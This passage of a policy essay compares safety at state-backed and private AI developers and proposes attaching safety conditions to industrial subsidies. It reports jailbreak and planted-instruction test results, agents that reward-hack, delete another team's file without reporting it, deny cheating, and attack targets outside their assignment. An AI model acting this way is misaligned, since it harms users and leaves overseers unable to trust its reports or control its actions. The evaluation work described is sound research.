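China's rules are the best evidence that a government can regulate developers it wants to succeed. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the authorities before offering the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. In practice, they need approval before a full launch. Even Baidu, a member of the science ministry's "national team" for AI since 2017, unveiled its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, after approval. By the end of 2024, the Cyberspace Administration had registered 302 services.

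A 2024 technical standard, which became the basis for a national standard in 2025, sets out the tests. Developers can run them or hire someone else to, and officials can try the service themselves.

| Test | Minimum sample | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Are the model's answers acceptable? | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Does it refuse questions that it should refuse? | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
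| Does it answer questions that it should answer? | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

Together these tests work much like a safety floor, because a high score in coding or mathematics can't make up for failing them. The limit on unnecessary refusals is clever, since a developer could otherwise pass by training its model to refuse almost everything sensitive. A company that fails loses permission to launch, but the standard doesn't take away its subsidies.

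The tests cover 31 risks in five groups. The first group includes calls to overthrow the state, separatism, damage to the country's image, terrorism, violence and pornography. The other four cover discrimination, commercial wrongdoing such as theft of trade secrets, violations of personal rights, and inaccurate or unreliable answers in specialized services. Many of these harms would concern regulators anywhere, but others are political, so a model could fail for giving an accurate answer about Chinese history.

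None of the 31 categories specifically covers help with biological weapons, computer hacking or a model that escapes human control. A tester might catch some dangerous instructions under terrorism or national security, but a developer could meet the numerical targets without examining these abilities in depth. The official AI Safety Governance Framework of 2025 discusses weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary.

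The filing duty also applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China. A laboratory can develop and use a powerful model internally without filing, and users abroad can download published weights that were never offered through a Chinese service. China's rules therefore do more to protect Chinese users from harmful chatbot output than to protect anyone from a dangerous model.

Even these rules were softened between the draft and the final version. The Cyberspace Administration's draft of April 2023 would have made developers guarantee the accuracy of their training data and included specific fines. The final version, which the state planning commission and the science and industry ministries also signed, required only effective steps to improve data quality. It dropped those fines and exempted research that developers don't offer to the public. The economic agencies wanted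 Chinese AI to grow, and the final version was closer to what they wanted, though it was still binding. The government was strictest about speech that could threaten its authority, and it had reason to take that danger seriously no matter who owned the chatbot.

### When the state owns shares

In 2026 the Trump administration was reportedly discussing whether to buy stakes in OpenAI and other leading laboratories. Zhang warns that this would create a conflict of interest, because the government may hesitate to act against a laboratory it partly owns, whether on safety, competition or anything else. The laboratory might also become too big to fail. OpenAI's finance chief had already caused controversy in 2025 by suggesting a federal "backstop" for the company's computing investments.

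Suppose the government owned 10% of a laboratory worth $800 billion, and delaying a model for safety tests cut the company's value by a tenth. The public stake would visibly lose $8 billion within days. If the tests prevented an accident, nobody could identify the money saved. The Japanese companies said safety work was hard to fund for the same reason.

Evidence from other industries supports the worry. In *When Governments Regulate Governments* (2016), the political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro compared public and private power plants, hospitals and water utilities in the United States. The public ones broke clean air and drinking water laws more often and were less likely to face penalties. However, governments owned these facilities outright, and many were local utilities that could pass a fine on to taxpayers or customers. A minority stake in a profitable company is a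 milder case. Fisman and Wang's results for Chinese companies also suggest that executives' political connections can matter more than state ownership.

The opposing argument is that a shareholder can give orders from inside the company, which a regulator can't easily do. Zhang sees the Chinese fund's interest in DeepSeek this way. DeepSeek has worked with Huawei to adapt its V4 models to Huawei's chips, and an investment would let the state coordinate more of that work. But the aim of that control is independence from Nvidia. Zhang gives no example of the fund using a stake to make a developer test more carefully, and a state that wanted a quick launch could use the same influence to shorten the tests.

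Whether a government's stake in a company gives it control depends on the rights attached to the shares. The US government agreed to hold its 9.9% stake in Intel passively, without a board seat, and to vote as the board recommends, with few exceptions. In 2021 Chinese state entities bought just 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and got the right to appoint one of its three directors. One of the buyers was a fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, which gained an inside view of the subsidiary. A passive stake in an AI laboratory would be worse for safety than a stake with a board seat, because the government would share in the profits from speed but gain no new way to slow the company down.

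### What race rhetoric has changed in the United States

American officials often say they must beat China, and companies have encouraged them. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces this argument through a decade of lobbying. In 2017 Sam Altman told intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project", a crash program to build artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. One official later concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. In 2025 OpenAI's proposals for the government's AI Action Plan mentioned China more than 30 times.

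Chinese policy documents give this story limited support. The government's 2025 AI+ plan concentrates on spreading AI through the economy and doesn't mention artificial general intelligence (AGI). The government also hasn't made a concerted effort to centralize computing power, which a state project to build AGI would need. But the leaders of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba say they are pursuing AGI, and the possible state investment in DeepSeek is a newer sign of official interest. The article's author has also co-written a paper against the race narrative, so the selection of evidence is not neutral.

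President Trump revoked the Biden administration's main AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day in office. The Republican platform had promised to repeal the order in July 2024, so DeepSeek's R1 model, released the same day as the revocation, cannot have prompted the decision. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, nevertheless cited R1 as proof that Trump was right. The practical loss for safety was small. The order had required developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training plans and share their safety test results, but it had not set a minimum level of safety.

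In California, the most important American state for AI, opponents of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required safety testing of powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, but his stated reason was that it judged models by their size instead of by how people used them. A year later, when talk of a race was even louder, he signed SB 53, a milder but still binding law that makes large developers publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with fines of up to $1 million per violation.

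Federal policy has changed most in permitting and funding. Executive orders in 2025 told agencies to let more data centers and power plants skip environmental reviews, a change that affects people living nearby but not how developers test their models. The Action Plan recommended steering federal AI funding away from states with burdensome AI rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike a budget bill's ban on enforcing such state rules. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told officials to withhold some broadband grants from states whose laws they considered too onerous. The United States therefore uses conditions on public money to reward states for regulating AI less.

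Washington could spread that condition abroad. Its export program offers selected companies loans, guarantees and insurance to build American AI systems in other countries. Brian Chen reads the order behind the program as letting officials make exports depend on "pro-innovation" regulation in the buyer's country. If they do, a government that wants American chips for its own national champion may have to weaken its rules to get them.

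## Measured safety of state-backed and other AI developers

None of these programs makes support depend on safety results, but the developers they support could still do well on safety. On most measures, state-backed developers do much worse than the three leading American companies and about as well as other developers that trail those three. Private companies also differ so much that any effect of state support is hard to see.

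### Company practice

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

| Company | State investment | Overall score | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
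|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Little or none | 2.66 | B− | B− |
| OpenAI | Little or none | 2.28 | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | Little or none | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | Little or none | 1.32 | C− | D− |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | From funds owned by Chinese cities | 0.88 | D− | C− |
| Alibaba Cloud | Little or none | 0.87 | D− | C− |
| xAI | Little or none | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Reportedly under discussion in 2026 | 0.47 | F | D− |
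| Mistral | From the French state investment bank | 0.33 | F | F |

The three companies with actual or possible state investment average 0.56. The other six average 1.63, but that figure includes the three leaders, which have far more money and more capable models. Without the leaders, the private average falls to 0.95.

The "current harms" column is the closest to a measure of safety performance, because it covers safety benchmarks, known incidents and protections built into products. In that column, the first group of trailing companies (Z.ai, DeepSeek and Mistral) received a C−, a D− and an F, and so did the second (Alibaba, Meta and xAI). Six companies are too few to prove that state investment makes no difference. DeepSeek's place in the first group is also debatable, though moving it to the private group hardly changes the averages.

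The state-backed companies score lower mainly in areas that depend on what a company publishes, such as its safety framework and its tests for dangerous abilities. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot tell poor disclosure from poor practice. A secretive developer that tests its models carefully would still get a low grade. The institute sent the companies a survey, and the five that answered took the top five places.

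### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised that by the next summit, in February 2025, they would publish a framework setting out which severe risks they would consider intolerable. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below the intolerable level. The signers included Naver, G42, Mistral and Zhipu, which have all had government backing at some point.

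Two of the four published a framework on time, Naver in June 2024 and G42 in February 2025. Naver did so more than a year before South Korea's contest began, so the contest can't have prompted it. Zhipu, now Z.ai, had not published a framework by mid-2026, and the Future of Life Institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. Mistral may have given one to European regulators, since the EU code of practice it signed requires a framework for the most powerful models but doesn't always require the company to publish it.

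The five American signers in the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, have all published frameworks, which is a better record on publication than that of the national champions. But xAI's framework has no procedure that links a dangerous test result to a decision about release, and the other four companies have weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold.

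### Refusals and misuse safeguards

Testers probe a model's refusals and filters with jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. The US government has tested several Chinese models this way. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with American ones. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely to obey malicious instructions that an attacker had planted in their material. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks with tools such as a browser.)

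CAISI has its own conflict of interest. It belongs to the Commerce Department, which promotes exports of American AI, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Still, a gap of 94% to 8% is too large to dismiss as the result of a biased choice of questions. The gap is poor evidence about state support because reports that China's national AI fund might invest in DeepSeek came a year later.

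In a later test, CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, censored its answers in Chinese about as heavily as R1-0528 did, but was relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. China's filing rules cover politically unacceptable answers, so Moonshot may have focused its censorship on the answers regulators would check. Developers might respond to a rule about biological weapons in the same way.

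The newest figures on misuse come from Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the American security startup launched in December 2026. Gray Swan keeps its questions private so that developers can't train on them. It measures how often a single jailbreak attempt gets help with a chemical or biological weapon:

| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
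| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

An attacker can improve on these seemingly low odds by trying repeatedly. If attempts were independent, someone seeking help with a chemical weapon would have an even chance of getting it after about 50 attempts on GPT-6.2 Astra and about 12 on Gemini 4 Neon.

Gray Swan also runs public contests in which people try to break anonymous models. In the November 2026 round, attempts succeeded 0.3% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant of 24 models, and 11.4% of the time against Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. Both come from private-sector American companies. For its *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research group FAR.AI tested safeguards meant to stop models from helping with cyberattacks as well as weapons, and also found large differences between providers. A provider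 could do well on one risk and badly on another.

### Agent misbehavior

A model that refuses every harmful request may still behave badly while doing ordinary work. Gray Swan measures one form of this, reward hacking, in which an agent cheats to appear to have completed its task. Testers ran 20 models through 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one in which an agent, told to free up space in shared storage, deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

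| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% each |
| Google Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| xAI Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Google Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were also among the worst, according to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026), though they cheated less than Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Z.ai, which has state investors, and Nvidia, which doesn't, are both near the bottom. Google's three models cover most of the range of scores, so a single model's score is a poor guide even to its developer.

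Low scores on this test don't rule out other kinds of misbehavior. In 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave five frontier models cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and most denied it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI also tested GPT-6 Astra, an earlier version of the model that cheats least on Gray Swan's test. In *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), it found that GPT-6 Astra attacked targets outside its assignment more often than two earlier OpenAI models did. The testers had turned off the filters that normally block such attacks to see what the model itself would try.

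### The South Korean results

In December 2025, South Korea's government published its first safety evaluation of a domestic model, Kanana Essence 1.5 from the internet company Kakao. The evaluators found it safer than Meta's Llama 3.1 and Mistral 0.3 on South Korean test sets, according to MLex's *South Korea conducts first AI-model safety evaluation in bid to develop expertise* (2025). Both foreign models dated from mid-2024, so Kanana benefited from more than a year of further progress. The result is also weak evidence about national champions, because Kakao applied to the science ministry's contest but did not make the final five.

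By April 2026 South Korea's AI Safety Institute had tested 42 models, but for all except Kanana it published only the model's name and the subjects of the tests. Lee Na-yeon reports that people in the industry suspect the institute was reluctant to reveal how the contest's models compared with those of the big foreign companies. The institute's director has since promised to publish future results in full unless the developer objects, but developers with bad results have the most reason to object.

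LG, one of the contest's three remaining teams, has published more detailed results on its own models. The *K-EXAONE Technical Report* (2026) gives safety scores for K-EXAONE, the first model LG built with the government's chips, and for its predecessor EXAONE 4.0, which LG released in July 2025, before the ministry chose its teams. LG used WildJailbreak, a public set of harmful and disguised requests, and KGC-Safety, a test it wrote to cover both Korean social issues and international ethical standards. Higher scores are better on both tests.

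| Model | Parameters | General knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | WildJailbreak | KGC-Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LG EXAONE 4.0 | 32 billion | 81.8 | No score | 62.8 | 58.0 |
| LG K-EXAONE | 236 billion | 83.8 | 49.4 | 89.9 | 96.1 |
| OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | 117 billion | 80.7 | 62.4 | 98.2 | 92.5 |
| Alibaba Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 84.4 | 25.0 | 85.5 | 66.2 |
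| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 671 billion | 85.0 | 73.1 | 79.1 | 73.0 |

LG's score on its own test rose from 58.0 to 96.1 in reasoning mode, in which the models work through a problem before answering. Without reasoning mode, the score rose from 45.6 to 88.4.

A developer's own test is weak evidence because the developer chooses the questions, decides what counts as a good answer, runs the test on rivals' models and can train its own model on similar material. The two safety columns suggest how much this matters. K-EXAONE beats OpenAI's model by 3.6 points on LG's test but trails it by 8.3 on the public one. Its lead over Alibaba's model shrinks from 29.9 points to 4.4. Part of the difference may be fair, since foreign developers have less reason to train their models on Korean sensitivities. Developers can also train for the public test, because its creators released a large set of training examples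 with it.

The telecom company KT also has its own Korean test, and KT's model did best on it. Wizwand (2026), a site that collects benchmark results, lists four models. Attacks succeeded 36.3% of the time against KT's model and 54% of the time against EXAONE 4.0, which did worst. KT competes with LG, but EXAONE 4.0 was easy to misuse in both companies' tests, so LG's low starting point was probably real.

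LG's score on the public test rose from 62.8 with EXAONE 4.0 to 89.9 with K-EXAONE, the closest available comparison of the same developer with and without a national program. The improvement is evidence against the idea that the contest led LG to neglect refusals. But K-EXAONE is also seven times as large and came half a year later, and LG might have made the same improvement with its own money. Neither test examines how the model behaves as an agent, or whether LG would have delayed a release over a bad result.

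In July 2026 LG AI Research reported that its K-EXAONE 2.0 averaged 94.6 across two tests, KGC-Safety and ROK-Fortress, which covers geopolitically sensitive subjects. The averages were 89.0 for Alibaba's Qwen3.5, 71.3 for Z.ai's GLM-5.1 and 65.2 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro Max. The announcement gave only averages. Tests built around South Korean sensitivities also tend to favor a South Korean model over Chinese ones.

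### Comparing similar developers

State-backed developers usually have less capable models and less money than other developers, and they often publish their models' weights. Any of these differences could lower a developer's safety score even if state backing itself had no effect.

Model size doesn't explain much in LG's results. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b has half as many parameters as K-EXAONE and did better on WildJailbreak, while DeepSeek's model, the largest, did worse than both. Capability is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the companies with the best models also have the most money for safety. Their models can also do more damage, so they need stronger safeguards. A weak model that gives poor instructions for an attack may be less dangerous than a strong model that gives good ones once in a hundred attempts.

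Published weights are a clearer handicap. Users can retrain a downloaded model to stop refusing, and the developer can't filter their requests. But a researcher measuring a program's effect on safety shouldn't always adjust for open weights. South Korea's contest requires its teams to publish their models, and Japan's program has a yearly target for releasing weights. In those countries, open weights are one way the program itself could reduce safety.

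The last four models in LG's table allow a reasonably fair comparison because all have downloadable weights and score within five points of each other on general knowledge, although DeepSeek's model is much better at repairing software. The only one of the four from a national contest came second on the public safety test. In Gray Swan's cheating results, open models from a chipmaker, a company with state investors and a company with mostly private investors were all near the bottom. These comparisons do not suggest that state support makes models much less safe, but they include too few models to detect a small effect.

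Some state-backed developers also test more widely than LG did. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), the Institute of Foundation Models, at a state-funded university in Abu Dhabi, tested its models on 88 sets of safety questions, with more than 16,000 scored answers per model. It also tested the largest version as an agent on 311 tasks, including direct malicious requests, planted instructions and attacks that escalated over several rounds. It ran both the questions and the agent tasks on Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash as well. A ministry could ask for tests of the same design, run by someone other than the developer.

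### How far behind the followers are

The best Chinese models are now close to the frontier. CAISI estimated in April 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best public models by 3 December. The research group Epoch AI put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in October. These estimates use different tests, so they don't prove that the gap more than halved between April and December.

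Most national programs' models are further behind the leading models. LG compared K-EXAONE 2.0 mainly with Chinese open models, and even South Korea's much larger frontier program aims only to come close to China's best models.

Followers put more pressure on a leader as the gap shrinks. Two months of testing a model for dangerous abilities uses up a quarter of a company's eight-month lead, but two-thirds of a three-month lead. Governments also have less time to react. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American testers prepared their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) between those dates.

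The leaders cite Chinese competition. Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind have all said they would support slowing or pausing development, but the Future of Life Institute notes that these offers apply only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including China, stop at the same time and on terms that others can verify. This is evidence that Chinese followers affect what the leaders are willing to promise, though a company that didn't want to pause would also have reason to set this condition. Each leader also has closer rivals at home. Even if every Chinese developer stopped, Anthropic would still have reason to hurry because of OpenAI and Google.

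Being close to rivals in capability doesn't guarantee a model customers. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking had less than 5% as many downloads in its first month as OpenAI's open gpt-oss models had in theirs. Downloads understate a model's reach because they don't count people who use it through its developer's website.

Moonshot, the follower closest to the frontier, has raised much of its money from private investors such as Alibaba and has not competed in elimination rounds run by a government ministry. The South Korean developers that have competed in such rounds are still too far behind to give Anthropic or OpenAI much reason to shorten their safety tests.

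## Turning industrial policy conditions into safety requirements

South Korea's science ministry takes chips away from developers that score badly, and it could do the same to developers whose models fail safety tests. Governments have attached many kinds of conditions to industrial subsidies and enforced some much better than others.

In *Industrial Policy with Conditionalities*, Mazzucato and Rodrik (2023) call support conditional only if the firm must also do something it would normally treat as an extra cost, such as training workers or cutting pollution. A firm that gets an export subsidy and then exports more is only responding to the incentive. By this definition, giving a developer chips to build a more capable model is an ordinary incentive, and requiring the model to pass a safety test in return is a condition.

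Mazzucato and Rodrik advise governments to set a clear goal and let firms decide how to reach it, because a long list of detailed conditions can stifle innovation. For example, a ministry might require a model to resist at least 99% of attempts to get help with a biological weapon, and let the developer choose between better training and better filters. Mazzucato and Rodrik also distinguish fixed conditions from negotiable ones. South Korea's ministry negotiates its criteria with the contestants every six months. Negotiation is reasonable for test methods, but developers that help set a minimum safety standard will probably propose one they already meet.

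Mazzucato and Rodrik chose their cases as illustrations and did not measure the conditions' effects, but they cite studies that measured the effects of some of the subsidies. In Britain, areas eligible for larger regional grants gained manufacturing jobs, mainly at smaller companies, while larger companies took the money but changed little. In Italy, officials ranked applicants partly on measurable criteria and partly on local politicians' judgments. Cingano and colleagues (2022) concluded that the program would have been substantially cheaper with less political discretion. A safety condition may therefore influence startups most, and the condition should depend on measured results wherever possible.

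Five of the older tools have plausible AI versions:

| Old tool | AI version | Who would run it | Does it need several developers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans released in stages | Chips released after safety tests | The ministry, using an outside tester's results | No |
| Export inspection | Outside testing before release | An independent safety institute and private specialists | No |
| Export sales | Acceptance by foreign buyers and testing bodies | The buyers and foreign institutes | No |
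| Elimination rounds | Elimination rounds with a safety floor | The ministry, using an outside tester's results | Yes, for the ranking |
| Joint research consortia | Shared safety research | A public institute or nonprofit | Preferably, though one developer can work with universities |

### What the United States enforced under the CHIPS Act

The CHIPS Act of 2022 set aside $39 billion to support semiconductor plants in the United States. The Commerce Department pays most companies after they prove they have reached a milestone, such as installing equipment. GAO's *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes three kinds of deadline. A company loses nothing if it misses the anticipated date for a milestone. If it misses the due date, it doesn't get the payment for that milestone. If it hasn't finished the whole project by the "clawback date", the department can demand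 its money back.

By April 2026, eleven companies had received payments for completing 24 milestones, all on time. The schedule has therefore worked so far, but it is still unclear whether the department would refuse to pay a company that finished late.

Intel got different terms in August 2025, when the department removed the unmet milestones from the company's six projects in exchange for a 9.9% stake. The department then declared the projects complete because Intel had already spent enough on eligible costs. Intel has received $7.865 billion, or 60% of everything the department had paid out by April 2026, and no longer has to report progress on the old milestones.

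The department weakened social conditions too. It amended workforce terms for nine companies, including by dropping requirements on employee childcare. It also removed profit-sharing agreements from two projects and revised the agreement for a third. President Trump had announced in March 2025 that he wanted to renegotiate the awards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act*. A later government could just as easily drop an AI safety condition that existed only in a funding agreement.

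The limits on expansion in China have a firmer basis because Congress wrote them into law, so officials cannot remove them by amending a contract. NIST told applicants that for ten years after an award, a company may not materially expand its chipmaking capacity in a "foreign country of concern", with limited exceptions. The Department of Commerce's *Preventing the Improper Use of CHIPS Act Funding* (2023) sets out how companies must report violations and how the department will enforce the rule. A legislature could also write minimum safety requirements into law and leave the details of the tests to an institute.

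Companies can also satisfy a condition without changing much. The law bars them from spending CHIPS grants on share buybacks, but the funding notice only invited them to promise not to buy back shares with their other money. *Why the CHIPS Act fell short of its strategic promise*, a critical commentary in the Washington Examiner, reports that GlobalFoundries made no such promise, won up to $1.5 billion and later announced $500 million in buybacks. Similarly, a rule against using state chips for risky training would do little if the developer could use its own chips instead, so a safety condition has to cover every model the developer releases, whoever paid for the computing.

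### Releasing compute in stages

South Korea gives each remaining team about 1,000 chips for six months. It could instead provide 700 at the start of a round and the other 300 once an outside tester confirms that the team's latest model meets the safety standard. For each month of delay, the team would lose 5% of its computing for the round, worth about 2 billion won ($1.5 million). A team with a minor fault would get the extra chips a little late, while one that ignored the standard would not get them at all that round.

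Governments have paid out funding in stages before. Britain's regional grants began with small payments, and officials made extra visits to risky projects. ARPA-E, an American agency that funds energy research, sets technical milestones and can withdraw money from projects that miss them. Chips are easier to control than grants, because a ministry that rents them out can cut off access, but it may have to go to court to recover money a firm has already spent.

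The arrangement could fail if the tester is short of staff. A careful developer would then go without chips while it waited to be tested, so the ministry should release the chips provisionally if the tester misses a deadline. The arrangement would also put little pressure on developers with plenty of their own chips.

Firms that are already behind will object that safety work slows them further. The ministry could support some of this work by giving each team another 50 chips for it, which would cost about 2 billion won a round. More chips can't replace lost time, but testers can reduce the delay by examining unfinished versions of a model while training continues. Some delay will remain, and China's experience with pollution targets suggests that a government should expect a serious safety condition to slow its progress somewhat.

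The ministry could hold back a final payment until the model has been in use for several months. Germany's state development bank, KfW, used a similar method for energy-efficient buildings. It lent at 0.75% interest when the long-term rate was 2.68%, then forgave part of the loan once inspectors had certified the finished building. Owners who met a higher standard got more debt relief, up to 25% of the loan for a new building and 40% for a renovation. In January 2023 one of the subsidized standards became the legal minimum for new buildings, and KfW stopped paying for it. A government could likewise first pay its champions to meet a new safety standard, then require every developer to meet it.

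The United States briefly tried to attach such terms to computing infrastructure. In January 2025 President Biden ordered agencies to lease federal land for AI data centers under conditions that included security standards and evaluations of the national security risks of models developed there. President Trump revoked the order that July. Jensen proposed a discount on compute for developers who pass a safety audit, which is milder because those who fail could still buy chips at full price.

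### Testing before release

South Korea's AI Safety Institute has no power over releases. The ministry could give it that power by writing into its funding contract that a team would lose its chips if it published a model without the institute's certificate. This would not require a licensing law, but the institute would have to finish its tests before the team published the model's weights.

Developers will try to prepare for the test. In a ZDNet Korea column, Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, notes that Motif had bought datasets related to the contest's capability index. Motif said it had done no special training to raise its score, and nobody has confirmed any cheating. Lee is concerned about the incentive, since an outside index becomes a target once it carries points. Artificial Analysis plans to change its tests and their weights regularly to prevent this, but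 the ministry had put the index into a fixed scoring table that it published in advance.

A ministry can reduce this problem by publishing the safety standard but keeping the test questions secret and replacing them every round. Secrecy won't help if a model detects that it is being tested, so testers also need records of how the model behaves in ordinary use. Even then, passing would be evidence that the model is safe but wouldn't prove it.

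Who pays the tester also matters. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a randomized trial in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. Officials assigned some auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories they audited cut their pollution. AI developers could pay into a similar fund, which an independent institute would use to hire private specialists in cyberattacks, biology or children's safety.

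Domestic testing will remain necessary even if foreign institutes do more of the work. The South Korean institute's director told Kim Dong-won that a model's safety results can differ between English and Korean, so good results abroad don't prove that the model is safe for South Korean users.

### Foreign buyers and public purchasing

The closest AI equivalent of an export sale would be a contract with a foreign bank, hospital or government that had done its own checks on the model. A ministry could also count results from foreign testing bodies. South Korea's institute has already studied the safety of AI agents with a Singaporean research body.

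These two kinds of evidence cover different risks. A bank will check whether a model leaks customers' data, but probably not whether it helps people make weapons. Testing bodies can examine that danger, though some, such as the American center CAISI, have their own conflicts of interest. A ministry could reduce the influence of any one government by requiring results from testing bodies in two countries.

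Sales are a poor test of safety for models with published weights, because people can download them without signing a contract or checking anything. A country that requires its champions to publish weights should therefore rely more on testing bodies than on buyers to assess safety.

Governments are large buyers too. The IMF's *Policy with a Purpose* (2024) puts public procurement at about $13 trillion a year worldwide and 20–40% of public spending in OECD countries. An agency could refuse to buy any model that lacks a safety certificate, including the national champion's.

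Governments can set terms for a model's behavior when they buy it. In July 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that follow "unbiased AI principles". If an agency ends a contract because the model doesn't meet those terms, the seller must pay to remove it. The order concerns political bias rather than dangerous abilities, but a government could write similar terms for safety. However, a ministry might buy its champion's model to keep the company going, and then treat the sale as evidence of quality.

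### Adding a safety floor to the August scores

The scores from South Korea's second round can show how the choice of rule affects a developer. The ministry published the totals in this table, but the safety scores, out of 100, are fictional. For simplicity, the example ignores the few safety points already in the published totals.

Under each rule, the ministry ends its support for one team. The first two rules combine the published total with the safety score. Safety counts for 4 of the 100 points under one and 20 under the other. Under the third rule, the ministry drops a team that scores below 65 on safety. If every team reaches 65, it drops the one with the lowest published total.

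| | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published total | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |
| Fictional safety score | 62 | 75 | 68 | 88 |
| Safety worth 4 points | 70.3 | 70.1 | 69.0 | **66.7, out** |
| Safety worth 20 points | 68.9 | 70.9 | **68.8, out** | 70.2 |
| Safety floor of 65 | **Fails, out** | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

Each rule eliminates a different team. When safety is worth 4 points, Motif loses despite having the safest model. When it is worth 20, LG loses by less than a tenth of a point. SK Telecom has the least safe model, but its other scores make up for it under both weightings, so only the safety floor eliminates it.

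Now suppose a team has one more month. It can spend the month on safety and raise its safety score by 5 points, or spend it on capability and gain 4 points on the capability index, which add 1 point to its published total.

| Rule | Gain from a month of safety work | Gain from a month of capability work | Who could save its place with a month of safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety worth 4 points | 0.2 points | 0.96 points | Nobody |
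| Safety worth 20 points | 1 point | 0.8 points | LG, at SK Telecom's expense |
| Safety floor of 65 | No points, but a team just below the floor can pass | 1 point, but no help to a team below the floor | SK Telecom, at Motif's expense |

With safety worth 4 points, even a perfect safety score would add only 0.5 points to Motif's result, and Motif needs 2.3 to catch LG. The two kinds of work earn the same reward when safety is worth about 17 points. That figure depends on how hard safety is to improve. If a month of work raised the safety score by only 2 points, safety would have to be worth about 33 points for the rewards to be equal.

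The floor gives SK Telecom a very strong reason to improve but gives Upstage and Motif none, much as China's death ceilings did nothing to reward places already well below them. A ministry could combine a floor with extra points for results above it. The floor would stop a developer from offsetting dangerous faults with a high capability score, and the points would give safer teams a reason to keep improving.

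The number of points assigned to a test can overstate the incentive it creates. Edaily reports that a 16-point gap between Motif and LG on the capability index became a gap of only about 4 points in the contest. Similarly, if all four teams scored between 90 and 95 out of 100 on an easy safety test worth 20 contest points, only 1 point would separate the best from the worst. The safety test therefore has to be hard enough to reveal differences between the teams.

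Chance matters more when a single cutoff decides a team's future. Suppose test scores vary around a model's true level with a standard deviation of 3 points. A model with a true score of 62 would have a 16% chance of reaching a cutoff of 65. If its developer could take the test three times and keep the best result, the chance would rise to 40%. If the ministry averaged the three results instead, the chance would fall to 4%. The ministry should therefore allow a new test after a developer fixes a fault, but not repeated attempts with an unchanged model.

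Scotland's offshore wind program set its minimum requirement too low. Developers wrote their own plans for spending in the local economy, and a developer can still get its final lease if it spends as little as 25% of what it promised. An AI developer that wrote its own safety target could exploit the same weakness.

A team that fell below a safety floor would probably challenge the result. When Motif objected to its elimination in August, the ministry promised a final decision within 15 days (Lee Gyu-lee, 2026, *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*). The ministry published the scores, but publishing the safety questions would ruin the test, so an independent panel would have to review them in private.

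### Sharing safety research

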